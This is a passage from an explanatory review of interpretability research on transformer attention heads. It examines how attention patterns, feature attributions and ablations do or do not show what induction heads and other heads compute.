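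To test the explanation, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from the key inputs of the heads that did most to link "Sally" to the final position, roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". The heads' values still contained the information about "Sally", so the failure must have come from the change in where the heads attended. The researchers had to intervene on this many heads, probably because others began to attend to "Sally" when the first ones stopped. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough.

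Kamath and colleagues acknowledged several limits of the method. It explains the score at one position, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at competing positions. In the "Mr Dursley" example, a score of 6 against three scores of 0 gave a weight of 0.99. If one of the other scores had also been 6, the weight would have fallen to about 0.50, but the explanation of the first score would not have changed. The researchers can inspect the competing scores by hand but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

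Many models also build the distance between two tokens into the score, and this information never appears in the residual stream. The analysis of "Aunt Sally" ignored position, although position would presumably matter in a text with several titled names. The remainder terms were a problem in another example, a multiple-choice question, where the researchers could not fully trace how the model had recognised the correct answer because the relevant inputs lay in the part of the vectors that the autoencoder had not rebuilt.

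A single attention score can also have many causes. When Kamath and colleagues renamed the aunt "Mary Sue" and ended the prompt with "Aunt Mary", the heads matched "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary", and separately matched the aunt-or-uncle feature with itself. They considered even this account far too simple, since they saw several other feature pairs contributing.

### Rhymes and line breaks

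*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for studying heads that uses QK attribution. The tool displays a head's attention over a large sample of ordinary text and feature attributions for its QK and OV circuits. The paper describes four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, each harder to explain than the one before.

One induction head also responds to rhyme. In one poem, both tokens of "gleam" attend to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared earlier in the poem, so this was not ordinary induction. The induction score misses such behaviour because it counts attention only where the same token has occurred earlier.

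The largest term in the attention score paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head's OV circuit then copied the line break, as a literal induction head would have done. A reader who saw attention to a line break could have guessed what the head copied, but not why the head attended to this line break rather than the others. The sound of the previous word could influence the match only because earlier parts of the model had recorded it at the line break. Luger and colleagues also found induction heads that match words across languages, words with their opposites, and "aunt" with "uncle".

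### One head with three behaviours

The second head was already known to help the model track line width. It attends from one line break to the previous one and, with help from character-counting heads in the layer before, computes the length of the current line. Luger and colleagues looked at its attention over general text and found two more behaviours. The tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It often does the same with long words, for instance from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

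A head can represent different tokens in similar ways, so Luger and colleagues also checked whether its queries, keys and outputs differed between the three behaviours. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which projects vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. The queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. They treated this as a clue rather than a test, because a difference visible in such a projection may have no effect on attention. Together with the token patterns, the clusters made them fairly confident that the behaviours are distinct.

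Even here, the researchers had not fully described what the head does. Attributions for individual years paired a "current token is 1" feature with a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers put each year into the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The attention patterns and feature attributions they had examined earlier had not revealed this cutoff. An explanation can therefore fit every example an analyst has checked and still imply the wrong rule.

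Heads with several behaviours seem to be common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists the ten features most closely associated with each head of GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, which suggests that about 90 percent of the heads perform at least two tasks. This estimate depends on the features, but the paper confirms one case without them. Head 10.2 copies digits and helps predict base64, a code made of letters, digits and a few symbols, at the end of web addresses. On test texts for each task, ablating this head affected the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer. Wang and colleagues had earlier labelled the same head a backup name mover in the indirect-object circuit.

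The head studied in *Successor Heads* (2023) mainly promotes the next item in a sequence, but it also promotes acronyms of earlier words. So a name such as "name mover" or "successor head" describes what a head does on the texts used to study it. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the growing catalogue of named heads partly for this reason.

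A head can have several behaviours without making its output ambiguous to later layers, because it can write along many directions and use different ones for years, words and line breaks. An MLP neuron always writes along one direction, so its output alone does not show which of its meanings applies. Luger and colleagues did not establish whether the line-width head separates its three behaviours in this way or depends on other heads to distinguish them.

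### Many examples that may share one behaviour

The third head came from the multiple-choice example in the 2025 paper. The prompt is a question about when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Kamath and colleagues had found that certain heads attend to the right option because a "correct answer" feature is active there, and had tested this by weakening the feature on option B and adding it to another option. In that setting, "answer selection" was a reasonable description of the head.

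On general text, none of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. The attended tokens gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing, which Luger and colleagues say is typical of heads in middle layers. PCA did not make the head's role clearer, since the vectors formed one continuous cloud.

Feature attributions suggested a more general description of the head. The keys contained features for content that the model had marked as relevant, and the queries contained features indicating that it was about to produce such content. Examples included a sentiment-classification function and a dialogue between two speakers. In every case examined, the OV circuit copied information from the attended position, but the features differed from case to case, so it was unclear whether the head had one behaviour or many that looked alike.

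The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that then pointed in nearly the same direction. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, which were almost unrelated in the residual stream but which the key matrix brought close together. The same was true on the query side. When the researchers did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features all concerned years.

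This favours a single behaviour, which was Luger and colleagues' best guess. They were not fully convinced, because they had examined only a few examples and had no description precise enough to test on the rest. Their caution seems justified, since a category like "relevant content" is loose enough to fit many examples after the fact.

### How a Zambian feature reached the word "a"

The last head attends mostly among places, people and sports teams. It attends to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although he is better known as a Net. In a test sentence, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid. These examples suggested that the head avoids attending between items that belong together, a pattern Luger and colleagues called same-set suppression.

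They tested this on 185 sentences that each listed five cities and ended by claiming that all five were in a particular country, when one was not. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with about 20 percent expected by chance.

To see how this happens, the researchers subtracted the averages and compared each country's query with the keys of various cities. The mean cosine similarity was −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's query and key matrices had reversed the relationship. The foreign city therefore seems to get the most attention mainly because the head lowers the scores of the other four. It doesn't have to match the country in any way, and a reader who took strong attention as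 a sign of relatedness would conclude the opposite of what the head computes.

The head was much harder to interpret on ordinary text. One passage described a trip to Zambia and mentioned Ivory Coast once. The head attended from "Ivory" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87, although that word has nothing to do with either country. In the QK attribution, the largest contribution to the score came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a".

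The Zambian feature came from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier in the passage. Another head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and wrote Zambian features into the residual stream at "a". The same-set head then used these features in its keys, an example of K-composition. In a heat map of the same-set head, the only clue would have been attention to the article "a".

Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" in the passage with other place names and measured the attention to "a" again:

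| Place name in the passage | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

Same-set suppression predicts the drop from 0.87 to 0.08. But the median for other countries was also far below 0.87, and all of them differ from Zambia just as Ivory Coast does. The mismatch therefore explains the low attention for Zambia better than the high attention for Ivory Coast. The replacements also changed only the query side, so the evidence that the Zambian feature at "a" mattered comes from the attribution and from the earlier head's OV circuit. Removing that feature from "a" would be a more direct test. The researchers thought they had isolated only part of what the head does with places, since many of its other examples did not clearly fit.

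### A previous-token head that passes on older context

A simple attention pattern can hide the same problem. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) studied sequences in which the next token depends on more than the current one. The sequences consist of chunks with the same tokens in different orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". In the second chunk "c" is followed by "a", and in the third it is followed by "b". An induction head that attends equally to every token that has followed "c" can't predict which one comes next.

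In every model tested, some induction heads came to attend to successors from the right kind of chunk as the sequence went on. The same happened in ordinary language. One prompt mentioned seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then ended with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 19.3 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco". Head 2.3, also an induction head, attended about equally to both.

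To find out where the information about context came from, Saanum and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the output of each head to predict whether the current chunk was of the same kind as the previous one. They called a head a context-matching head if its classifier succeeded. Head 13.4 was one of these, with a classifier accuracy above 90 percent, although its attention pattern is that of a plain previous-token head.

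They proposed that the vector at the previous token already contains information about the tokens before it. A chain of previous-token heads can pass this information forward one step at a time, so a head that attends only one token back can still output information about a much longer stretch of text.

They then set the output of head 13.4 to zero and examined induction head 14.3 in the next layer. It still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one, but its ability to choose those from the right kind of chunk fell almost to chance, which was 33 percent. If head 13.4 had supplied only the identity of the previous token, removing it should have disrupted attention to successors in general. The survival of this attention also suggests that other heads can supply the previous token's identity.

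The experiment covers one pair of heads, but broader tests support its result. Saanum and colleagues ablated all the context-matching heads in each model and, as a control, an equal number of random heads that did not encode the kind of chunk. Removing the context-matching heads reduced prediction accuracy much more than removing the control heads did, and made the induction heads worse at selecting the right successors. Four models from other families or generations gave similar results. The ablations show that later heads depend on the information in the context-matching heads' outputs, whereas the classifiers alone would have shown only that it was present.

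### What feature-level analysis assumes

Feature-level analysis avoids many of the problems with inferring a head's input from the attended word. It can identify information about a rhyme at a line break, or about Zambia at the word "a", which an attention pattern can't show. But it replaces word labels with feature labels, which also need supporting evidence.

The sum of feature pairs equals the attention score whatever dictionary the researcher uses, because the remainder terms absorb everything the dictionary misses. This match therefore does not support the claim that the features are units the model itself uses.

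There is reason to doubt that sparse autoencoders recover the true features of the vectors they are trained on. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features and trained four types of sparse autoencoder on them. In the more realistic of two settings, the autoencoders accounted for 71 percent of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth type recovered 43 percent.

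The researchers also worked with real language models, whose true features are unknown. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns stayed random or close to random. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, while the ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. A feature that looks meaningful, or even supports a successful edit, is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own units. These figures do not apply directly to the study by Luger and colleagues, which used a different kind of dictionary with 10 million features, but the same question arises there.

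Dictionaries also vary between training runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that two runs of the same autoencoder with different random seeds shared only about 30 percent of their features. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), however, the features that reappear carry most of the useful information, and the subspaces that features span often remain even when individual features change. A second dictionary might therefore divide up the information about Zambia differently without losing it, which would change the list of feature pairs but could leave the broader explanation intact.

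Researchers disagree about whether such dictionaries are necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

Some of the best evidence in the *HeadVis* paper does not depend on features. The test on 185 sentences used only attention weights, the comparison of countries and cities used the head's queries and keys, and the replacements for "Ivory Coast" changed only the text. The features were still useful, because without them the researchers would have had little reason to connect the word "a" with Zambia. In that example, feature attribution was a source of hypotheses to test by other means, which is the role others have proposed for attention patterns.

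Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, chose a property in advance instead of using a trained dictionary. The property might be whether an item belongs to the category that a prompt asks about. They compared how a head's queries combine with keys that have the property and with keys that lack it. The difference shows which directions the head uses to match the property.

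In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping these parts of the keys between two items moved attention from one to the other much more than swapping random parts of the same size. Some attention did not move, so the head must also have used other information. For prompts about which box contains which object, Lee and colleagues divided each score into a part due to the object's identity, a part due to its place in the list, and an unexplained part. Reporting the unexplained part is an advantage over listing the largest feature pairs. But the method can find only what the person using it already suspects, and Lee and colleagues pointed out that a property defined by people may not be a unit the model uses.

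The individual head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in which each learned feature could draw on several heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They took this as moderate evidence that some attention behaviours are spread over several heads. If so, even a complete feature analysis of one head would describe only part of such a behaviour. They also could not closely reconstruct whole attention patterns from a reasonable number of simple pairs of query and key features.

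Most researchers also have easier access to attention patterns than to feature attributions. Anthropic's released *headvis* code calculates its standard measures of each head from attention scores and weights, but feature attributions require a sparse dictionary that users have to obtain separately. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the website Neuronpedia had made the tool available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. To demonstrate it, they found an induction head in Qwen3.5-0.8B by ranking the model's 192 heads by induction score, which would not count a match between "gleam" and "dream".

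## Whether heads with the right pattern carry the behaviour

Ablating the heads that score highly for a pattern tests whether the model's behaviour depends on them. The model may do just as well without a head, even if that head attends to the right position and writes something useful.

### Removing heads chosen by their pattern

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) gave three models 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. Each sequence contained one token A followed by a token B, then ended with A again, so an induction head should predict B. Xu scored every head by its selectivity, which is its attention to B divided by its average attention to other positions. The cutoff was 50, which a head reaches in sequences of this length when about 16 percent of its attention is on B. Xu then set the output of all heads above the cutoff to zero and, as a matched control, did the same to random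 heads from the same layers.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Without the chosen heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

In Pythia and OLMo, the chosen heads were necessary, unlike the random ones. The result for OLMoE is less clear, because removing random heads also eliminated 3.5 of the 4.8 points. Xu attributes this to the many other heads in those layers that help with induction. On ordinary web text, however, removing OLMoE's four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads.

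Pythia 1B got 81 of the 2,000 sequences right before the ablation and 5 afterwards, and OLMo 1B went from 20 to 1. The starting accuracies are very low but still far above chance, since the tokens came from a pool of 9,900. The models were therefore doing something like induction on those sequences and needed the chosen heads for it. But accuracy counts only sequences where B is the model's top prediction. In the other 96 to 99 percent, the heads may have made B much more likely or had no effect. The experiment therefore shows that the heads were necessary for a few successes, but not that they carry most of the model's ability to do induction.

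A low starting accuracy also makes the controls unreliable. In OLMo, removing random heads raised the number of correct answers from 20 to 44, while removing the induction heads lowered it by only 19. Each control figure in the table comes from a single random draw. Xu repeated the control in Pythia 1B with larger random sets, matched to the 11 heads with a selectivity of at least 10. Removing those 11 heads left an accuracy of zero, and nine random draws gave accuracies between 0.65 and 36.05 percent, so at least one random set was almost as damaging. Xu looked for a cause of this variation but did not find one.

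A smaller model with 124 million parameters provides a better test because its accuracy was 16.1 percent before any heads were removed. Xu chose six of its heads by how much their outputs varied from one text to another, without looking at attention. Removing all six reduced accuracy to 0.85 percent, compared with 10.6 percent for a matched control. Three of the six had the induction pattern, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. The other three attended to the previous token, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy by at most 1 point. In this model, the attention pattern did distinguish the heads that mattered most individually.

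### Five heads and a community of thirty

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used a task on which the models do much better. Each text consisted of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. GPT-2 small had an average loss of 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the copy. Wang (not the Wang who led the indirect-object study) called the difference of 12.40 nats the induction gain.

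Wang describes five heads as induction heads identified by their behaviour, but chose them by attention alone, so they are in effect the five heads with the highest induction scores. Replacing their outputs with averages removed 60.8 percent of the gain, compared with a median of 0.5 percent for matched controls. This is strong evidence that the score identifies heads that contribute to the gain, since the comparison with controls could easily have failed.

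Removing the five induction heads still left more than a third of the gain. To find what produced the rest, Wang extended Elhage and colleagues' composition measure to all parts of the model, linked the heads with unusually strong connections and used a clustering algorithm to divide them into communities. One community of thirty heads contained all five induction heads. Removing it destroyed 94.7 percent of the gain, compared with a median of 1.9 percent for five matched controls. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.09 for removing the five heads alone, so the community also contributes to predictions that don't involve induction. Wang did not remove any of the other communities, so the experiment does not show whether induction depends on this one in particular or would be disrupted by removing any group of heads so closely connected.

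The top five heads mattered much less in some larger models. The table gives the share of the induction gain that each ablation destroyed.

| Model | Top five heads | Whole community (heads) | Random, same layers | Random, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 93.4% (47) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 108.5% (184) | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 101.3% (32) | 97.1% | 63.5% |
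| Pythia-160m | 60.0% | 86.2% (25) | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 97.1% (443) | 90.5% | 2.9% |

A value above 100 percent means the model predicted the copy even worse than it predicted the first block. The GPT-Neo results provide little evidence about induction, since ablating random heads also removed most of its gain. In Pythia-2.8B, the control from the same layers is also uninformative, because the community is so large that half of the "random" heads belonged to it.

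The low figures for GPT-2 medium and large may reflect how few heads Wang removed rather than a failure of the induction score. Wang removed five heads from every model, whether it had 144 heads or 720, and a larger model may have many more heads with the same pattern. In Pythia 410M, Xu found 11 heads above the cutoff. Removing three heads chosen partly by their induction pattern lowered the model's accuracy from 3.7 to 0.85 percent, and removing all 11 lowered it to zero. A fairer test of the score in GPT-2 large would remove every head above some threshold.

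### The head that mattered most had a low score

*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger mismatch in a small transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. The model saw pairs of images, each with a label for which image ranked higher, and then had to label one of those pairs again. It could do this by finding where the pair appeared earlier and copying its label.

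The researchers measured the induction strength of each second-layer head, defined as its attention to the correct token in the context minus its average attention to the incorrect ones. They then removed these heads one at a time. Head 4 had a low induction strength, but removing it did by far the most damage. Removing any of the others, including those with high induction strength, made little difference.

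Next they kept head 4 and one other second-layer head and removed the remaining six. Accuracy now rose with the other head's induction strength. Induction strength therefore predicted how much a head could contribute when no similar head was available, although it had not predicted how much removing that head would hurt the intact model.

Geerts and colleagues suggested that head 4 passes on essential information while the other heads do the matching. They did not test what that information is, and the ablations come from a single trained model. Setting the head's output to zero might also have removed a constant signal that the output layer relied on.

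### Patterns and ablation effects during training

If a pattern shows that a head is doing its job, the two should appear at about the same time in training. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, checked this with a procedure called a closure test:

1. Run the model on 2,000 texts and record the loss, the accuracy and the logit of the correct token.
2. Set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero and measure the changes.
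3. Do the same for five random sets of the same number of heads.
4. Express the result for each measure as

z = (change without the chosen heads − average change in the controls) / standard deviation of the controls

The chosen heads pass if removing them makes all three measures worse, at least one measure is clearly outside the range of the controls, and at most one control raises the loss as much.

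Xu first applied the test to groups of heads that tended to focus sharply on the same texts. All four groups from Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B passed, one weakly. A group of 22 heads in OLMoE failed, although the clustering behind it was much better than chance. Removing this group lowered the loss by 0.65 nats on the texts used to find it, compared with 0.08 for random heads.

To compare heads across training, Xu took those that had a given pattern at the end of training and measured their selectivity and importance at earlier checkpoints. A positive z for loss or a negative z for accuracy means more damage than in the controls.

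| Checkpoint | Final pattern of the heads | Selectivity at the time | z for loss | z for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, step 256 | First token | 1.0 | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| Pythia, step 512 | Previous token | 74 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| Pythia, step 1000 | First token | 3.1 | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| Pythia, step 3000 | First token | 8.7 | +3.5 | −8.0 |
| OLMo, step 1000 | First token | 0.6 | +0.4 | −6.1 |
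| OLMoE, step 100,000 | First token | 29.6 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE, step 200,000 | First token | 187 | −0.1 | −5.8 |

At step 1000, the OLMo heads that later became first-token heads attended less to the first token than to an average position, yet removing them reduced accuracy far more than removing random heads. Pythia's previous-token heads had a sharp pattern at step 512, but removing them did no harm. Xu concluded that pattern and function are distinct, since either can appear without the other. The OLMoE results also support this, because selectivity rose sixfold between two checkpoints, while removing the heads affected accuracy about as much, relative to the controls, at both.

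### How far these results support the conclusion

The biggest problem is that Xu classified the heads at the end of training. The OLMo result shows that heads that later attend to the first token were already useful at step 1000, but they may have been doing a different job with a different pattern. In an earlier study of the same models, Xu found three heads in Pythia that began as induction heads and ended as first-token heads. Removing them soon after they formed lowered induction accuracy by 10.2 points, while removing them at the end of training did not lower it. Someone who called them "first-token heads" throughout would wrongly conclude that their function came before their pattern, when one function had replaced another. OLMo had no comparable head to check, so this is only a possible explanation of its result.

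Xu also does not say how many heads the tests across training removed. The number matters because removing a large part of a network would damage almost any ability. By the earlier study's count, about 207 of OLMo's 256 heads are first-token heads by the end of training. That leaves only 49 others, too few for a control set of the same size, so the tests must have used a smaller selection or a different classification.

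With only five random controls, the chosen heads would be the most damaging of the six sets one time in six even if they were no different from random heads. The z of −6.1 depends on a standard deviation estimated from those five controls, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the effects of random ablations follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, which would put z between about −10 and −2. The distribution may also be far from normal, judging by how widely the random ablations in Pythia 1B varied.

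An ablation can also reduce accuracy while improving the average loss. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.30 and its closest rival 0.28, and an ablation swaps them. The model's answer is now wrong, but the loss on that token rises by only 0.07. If the same ablation doubles the probability of another correct token from 0.001 to 0.002, the loss there falls by 0.69 and accuracy stays the same. In OLMo at step 1000, the loss was only 0.4 standard deviations worse than in the controls, so the claim that these heads mattered depends on accuracy alone.

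Xu recommends the logit of the correct token as the main measure, but a lower logit need not mean a worse prediction, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In one test on Pythia, removing nine heads lowered this logit by 3.00 on average but raised the loss by only 0.05. The loss is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, minus the correct token's logit, so that logarithm must have fallen by 2.95. This would happen if the logits of the other likely tokens had dropped by about as much as the correct one's. Xu instead took the difference between the logit and loss changes as a sign that later layers had partly made up for the missing heads. The drop in accuracy from 27.9 to 21.1 percent is better evidence that these heads mattered.

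The results are still evidence against treating selectivity as a measure of importance. The previous-token result is more direct evidence, because those heads had the pattern when Xu removed them. The results are weaker evidence that a function can exist before its own pattern. Testing that would require choosing heads by what they do at each checkpoint and sampling many more controls.

A mismatch between pattern and effect can have at least three causes: other heads may do the same job, later parts of the model may not yet use what the head writes, or the score may measure the wrong thing.

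### Heads that cover for one another

Xu found a clear case of redundancy in a 51-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, some of which contained a secret code. When a question about the code followed, four heads in the first layer attended to the place where the code had appeared in the story.

| Heads removed | Selectivity for the code | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.843 |
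| Head 0.3 | 42 | 0.831 |
| Head 0.6 | 43 | 0.807 |
| Head 0.14 | 76 | 0.772 |
| Head 0.15 | 95 | 0.596 |
| All four | | 0.151 |
| Four other heads in the layer | 7 to 14 | 0.847 |

Removing a more selective head reduced performance more. The four separate reductions add up to 0.37, but removing all four heads together reduced performance by 0.69. When one head was removed, the others evidently compensated for part of the loss. An analyst who had tested only head 0.3 would have found almost no effect and might have dismissed its pattern as irrelevant.

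Wang found something similar in GPT-2 small. Removing the previous-token head 4.11 reduced the induction gain by 1.9 percent, and removing the 24 other community members, not counting the five induction heads, reduced it by 13.5 percent. Removing all 25 together reduced it by 72.9 percent. Some of the 24 can probably supply what head 4.11 normally supplies.

Wang also used redundancy to explain why the whole community mattered more than the five induction heads, but it cannot be the full explanation. If the other 25 heads were only backups, removing them would do little harm while the five induction heads were still there. Removing the 25 destroyed 72.9 percent of the gain, however, compared with 60.8 percent for removing the five. Some of the 25 must therefore provide information that the induction heads need. This would also explain why the two losses add up to more than 100 percent, since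 breaking either of two consecutive steps stops the same process.

To detect redundancy, then, a researcher has to remove similar heads together, or keep one and remove the rest, as Geerts and colleagues did.

### A pattern that nothing uses yet

Redundancy is a less likely explanation for Pythia's previous-token heads at step 512, because Xu removed them as a group. The removal may have missed some heads that had the pattern then but lost it later, although Xu found that few heads in this model left the previous-token class.

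A previous-token head contributes to induction only if a later head uses what it writes. The head that became Pythia's strongest induction head had an induction selectivity of only 3.9 at step 512, which rose to 172 by step 3000. The previous-token heads may therefore have been marking tokens at step 512 before there were induction heads to use that information. By the end of training, removing eight previous-token heads lowered Pythia's induction accuracy from 4.05 percent to zero.

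The control for that last result is doubtful. Xu lists the same control accuracies for the previous-token heads as for the induction heads in all three models, although the sets differ in size and come from different layers. Xu appears to have reused the earlier controls instead of drawing new ones.

Another possibility is that the heads attended to the previous token at step 512 but did not yet copy its identity. Their patterns would look the same either way. Checking what the heads wrote at that step would distinguish the two possibilities, and repeating the ablation at step 3000 would show whether the heads began to matter once induction heads had formed.

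### A score for the wrong step

An induction score measures only one of the steps in induction, so a previous-token head can score near zero and still be necessary. Head 3.15 in OLMoE is a less expected example. It attends to the earlier copy of the current token, not to the token after that copy, and its induction selectivity never rose above 1 during training. Yet when Xu removed it, induction accuracy fell by 3.2 points from a baseline of about 4.8, compared with 0.5 points for random heads in the same layer.

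Two other heads in OLMoE show that a falling score can mislead. Head 6.1's induction selectivity fell from 156 to 1, by which time the head attended to earlier copies of the current token. Removing it at the end of training still lowered performance by 3.1 points. Head 10.2's selectivity fell less, from 59 to 20, as the head became a first-token head, but removing it lowered performance by only 0.3 points.

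Xu regards finding the earlier copy as a normal part of induction. The usual circuit, a previous-token head and an induction head, does not need a separate head for this, but the variant that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2 does. Xu did not trace how the output of heads 3.15 and 6.1 reaches the induction heads, so the ablations show that OLMoE needs these heads but not why.

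## Whether induction scores support claims about in-context learning

Xu and Wang's ablations tested whether high-scoring heads help a model repeat random tokens. Olsson and colleagues had made a much larger claim, that such heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. People use "in-context learning" for different abilities, and the evidence for this claim depends on which one they mean.

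An induction score is closest to a measure of copying, as when a model continues "Mr Dursley said Mr" with "Dursley", which is already in the text. Connecting the score to two other in-context abilities requires separate evidence. One is predicting later tokens better than earlier ones, for whatever reason, so that loss falls over the context. The other is few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples, as when it completes "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt.

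### How Olsson and colleagues measured heads and learning

Olsson and colleagues' prefix-matching score is a head's average attention, on a repeated block of random tokens, to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write it as follows for a block of s tokens, repeated without its last token:

score = (A_{s+1,2} + A_{s+2,3} + … + A_{2s−1,s}) / (s − 1)

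In the sequence "A B C D A B C", an induction head should attend from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and from the second C to D. If those three attention weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the induction score is their mean, 0.8. Scores vary continuously from head to head, so researchers have to choose the cutoff above which they call a head an induction head.

To measure in-context learning, the researchers subtracted the loss at the 500th token of a text from the loss at the 50th, averaging over many texts. After the early part of training, the difference was about 0.4 nats, which means that the model typically assigned the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

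The difference in loss was nearly the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. The larger models were better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens. The ability to learn tasks from examples improves greatly with model size, so a measure that gives these models similar scores is unlikely to reflect it. Olsson and colleagues knew that other researchers used "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, and they chose the loss measure because it did not depend on a particular set of tasks.

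### Six lines of evidence

The study covered 34 models. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the large ones had up to 40 layers. The researchers saved copies of each model during training, which let them compare when different abilities appeared.

In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The drop in loss from early to late in the context grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during the same part of training. Predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* changed as induction would suggest. The models got better at finishing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. One-layer models, which cannot form the usual induction circuit, showed no such transition.

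However, shared timing is weak evidence of causation. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that at this moment models might learn a general ability to combine heads across layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. They also had only about 15 saved copies of each large model, too few to time the changes precisely.

Their second argument came from changing the architecture. Induction needs keys that represent the previous token, which ordinary one-layer models lack, so the researchers let each head mix neighbouring keys:

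new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

For each head, the model learns a value α, and σ(α), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of a token's key comes from that token rather than the one before it. If σ(α) is 0.2, the key at "Dursley" in the example is mostly the key for "Mr", so a later "Mr" can match it directly. With these smeared keys, one-layer models showed the large fall in loss that they had lacked, and two-layer models showed it earlier. This is better evidence than timing alone because the researchers caused the change. But smeared keys make any computation on pairs of neighbouring tokens easier, so induction may not be the only thing that improved.

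The ablations are the best evidence in Olsson and colleagues' paper. In small attention-only models, removing heads one at a time showed that almost all of the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens came from induction heads. Removing most other heads made the measured fall larger. Olsson and colleagues suggested that a damaged model can no longer predict some tokens from general knowledge, so copying from the context can contribute more. In a hypothetical example, an ablation raises the loss at the 50th token from 3.0 to 3.3 and at the 500th from 2.6 to 2.7. The model is worse at both positions, but its in-context learning score rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

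They did not run ablations on the large models, where the cost grows faster than model size. For these they gave examples from a 13-billion-parameter model instead:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies repeated text | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Helps with translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Matches abstract patterns | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The last head was tested on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. About 65 percent of its attention went to earlier lines of the same type. The translation head often did not directly raise the logit of the right translation, and Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers process its output further. An ablation could have tested whether the translation depended on this head.

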